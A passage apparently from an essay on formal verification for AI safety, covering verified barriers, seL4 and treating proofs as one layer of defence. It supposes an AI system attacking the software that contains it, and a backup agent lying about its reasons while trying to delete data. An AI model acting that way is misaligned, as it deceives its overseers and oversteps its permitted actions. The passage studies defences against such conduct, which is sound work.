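For claims about knowledge, cautious world models also have the same limits as the unrestricted environments used in model checking. They can't be used to establish that an agent doesn't know something, and they may allow so much behaviour that the agent knows very little in the model.

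Some verification researchers have the more modest goal of verifying the software that an AI system might attack, such as the programs that control remote access to servers, and the barriers that limit what the system can do. They don't try to prove that the system is aligned, and they regard proofs about the networks themselves as a dead end for now. They treat a proof as one layer of defence among several, because an attacker can still exploit whatever the formal model leaves out. The record of seL4 and the fuzzing of lean-zip support this position, since the verified code held up well and the bugs appeared around it.

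Guaranteed safety mostly concerns the effects of a system's actions, so it could succeed without determining what the system believes. A verified barrier could stop the backup agent from deleting anything without a signed approval, even if the agent lied about its reasons for asking.
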